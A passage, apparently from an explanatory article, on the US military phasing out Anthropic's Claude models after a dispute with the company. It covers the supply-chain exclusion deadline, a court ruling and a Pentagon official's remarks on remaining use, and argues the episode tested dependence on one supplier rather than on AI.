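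The military depended on Claude most. It gave itself 180 days to remove the models, and Freedom Bunker reports that it used them to support operations in the war with Iran after talks with the company had collapsed. The deadline to end all Anthropic-related activity was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. He ruled out its use in war activities, in the supply chain and for anything Anthropic refused to do, but he did not rule out all use.

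None of this shows that Claude was making the military's decisions. The court record describes Claude as a tool for analysis and other tasks, and the dispute was partly about whether it could ever choose targets. Its removal tested the government's dependence on one company rather than on AI, because the government could turn to OpenAI and other suppliers. Switching suppliers is a little like Spain's police replacing VioGén with a rival algorithm, since they would still be relying on an algorithm.
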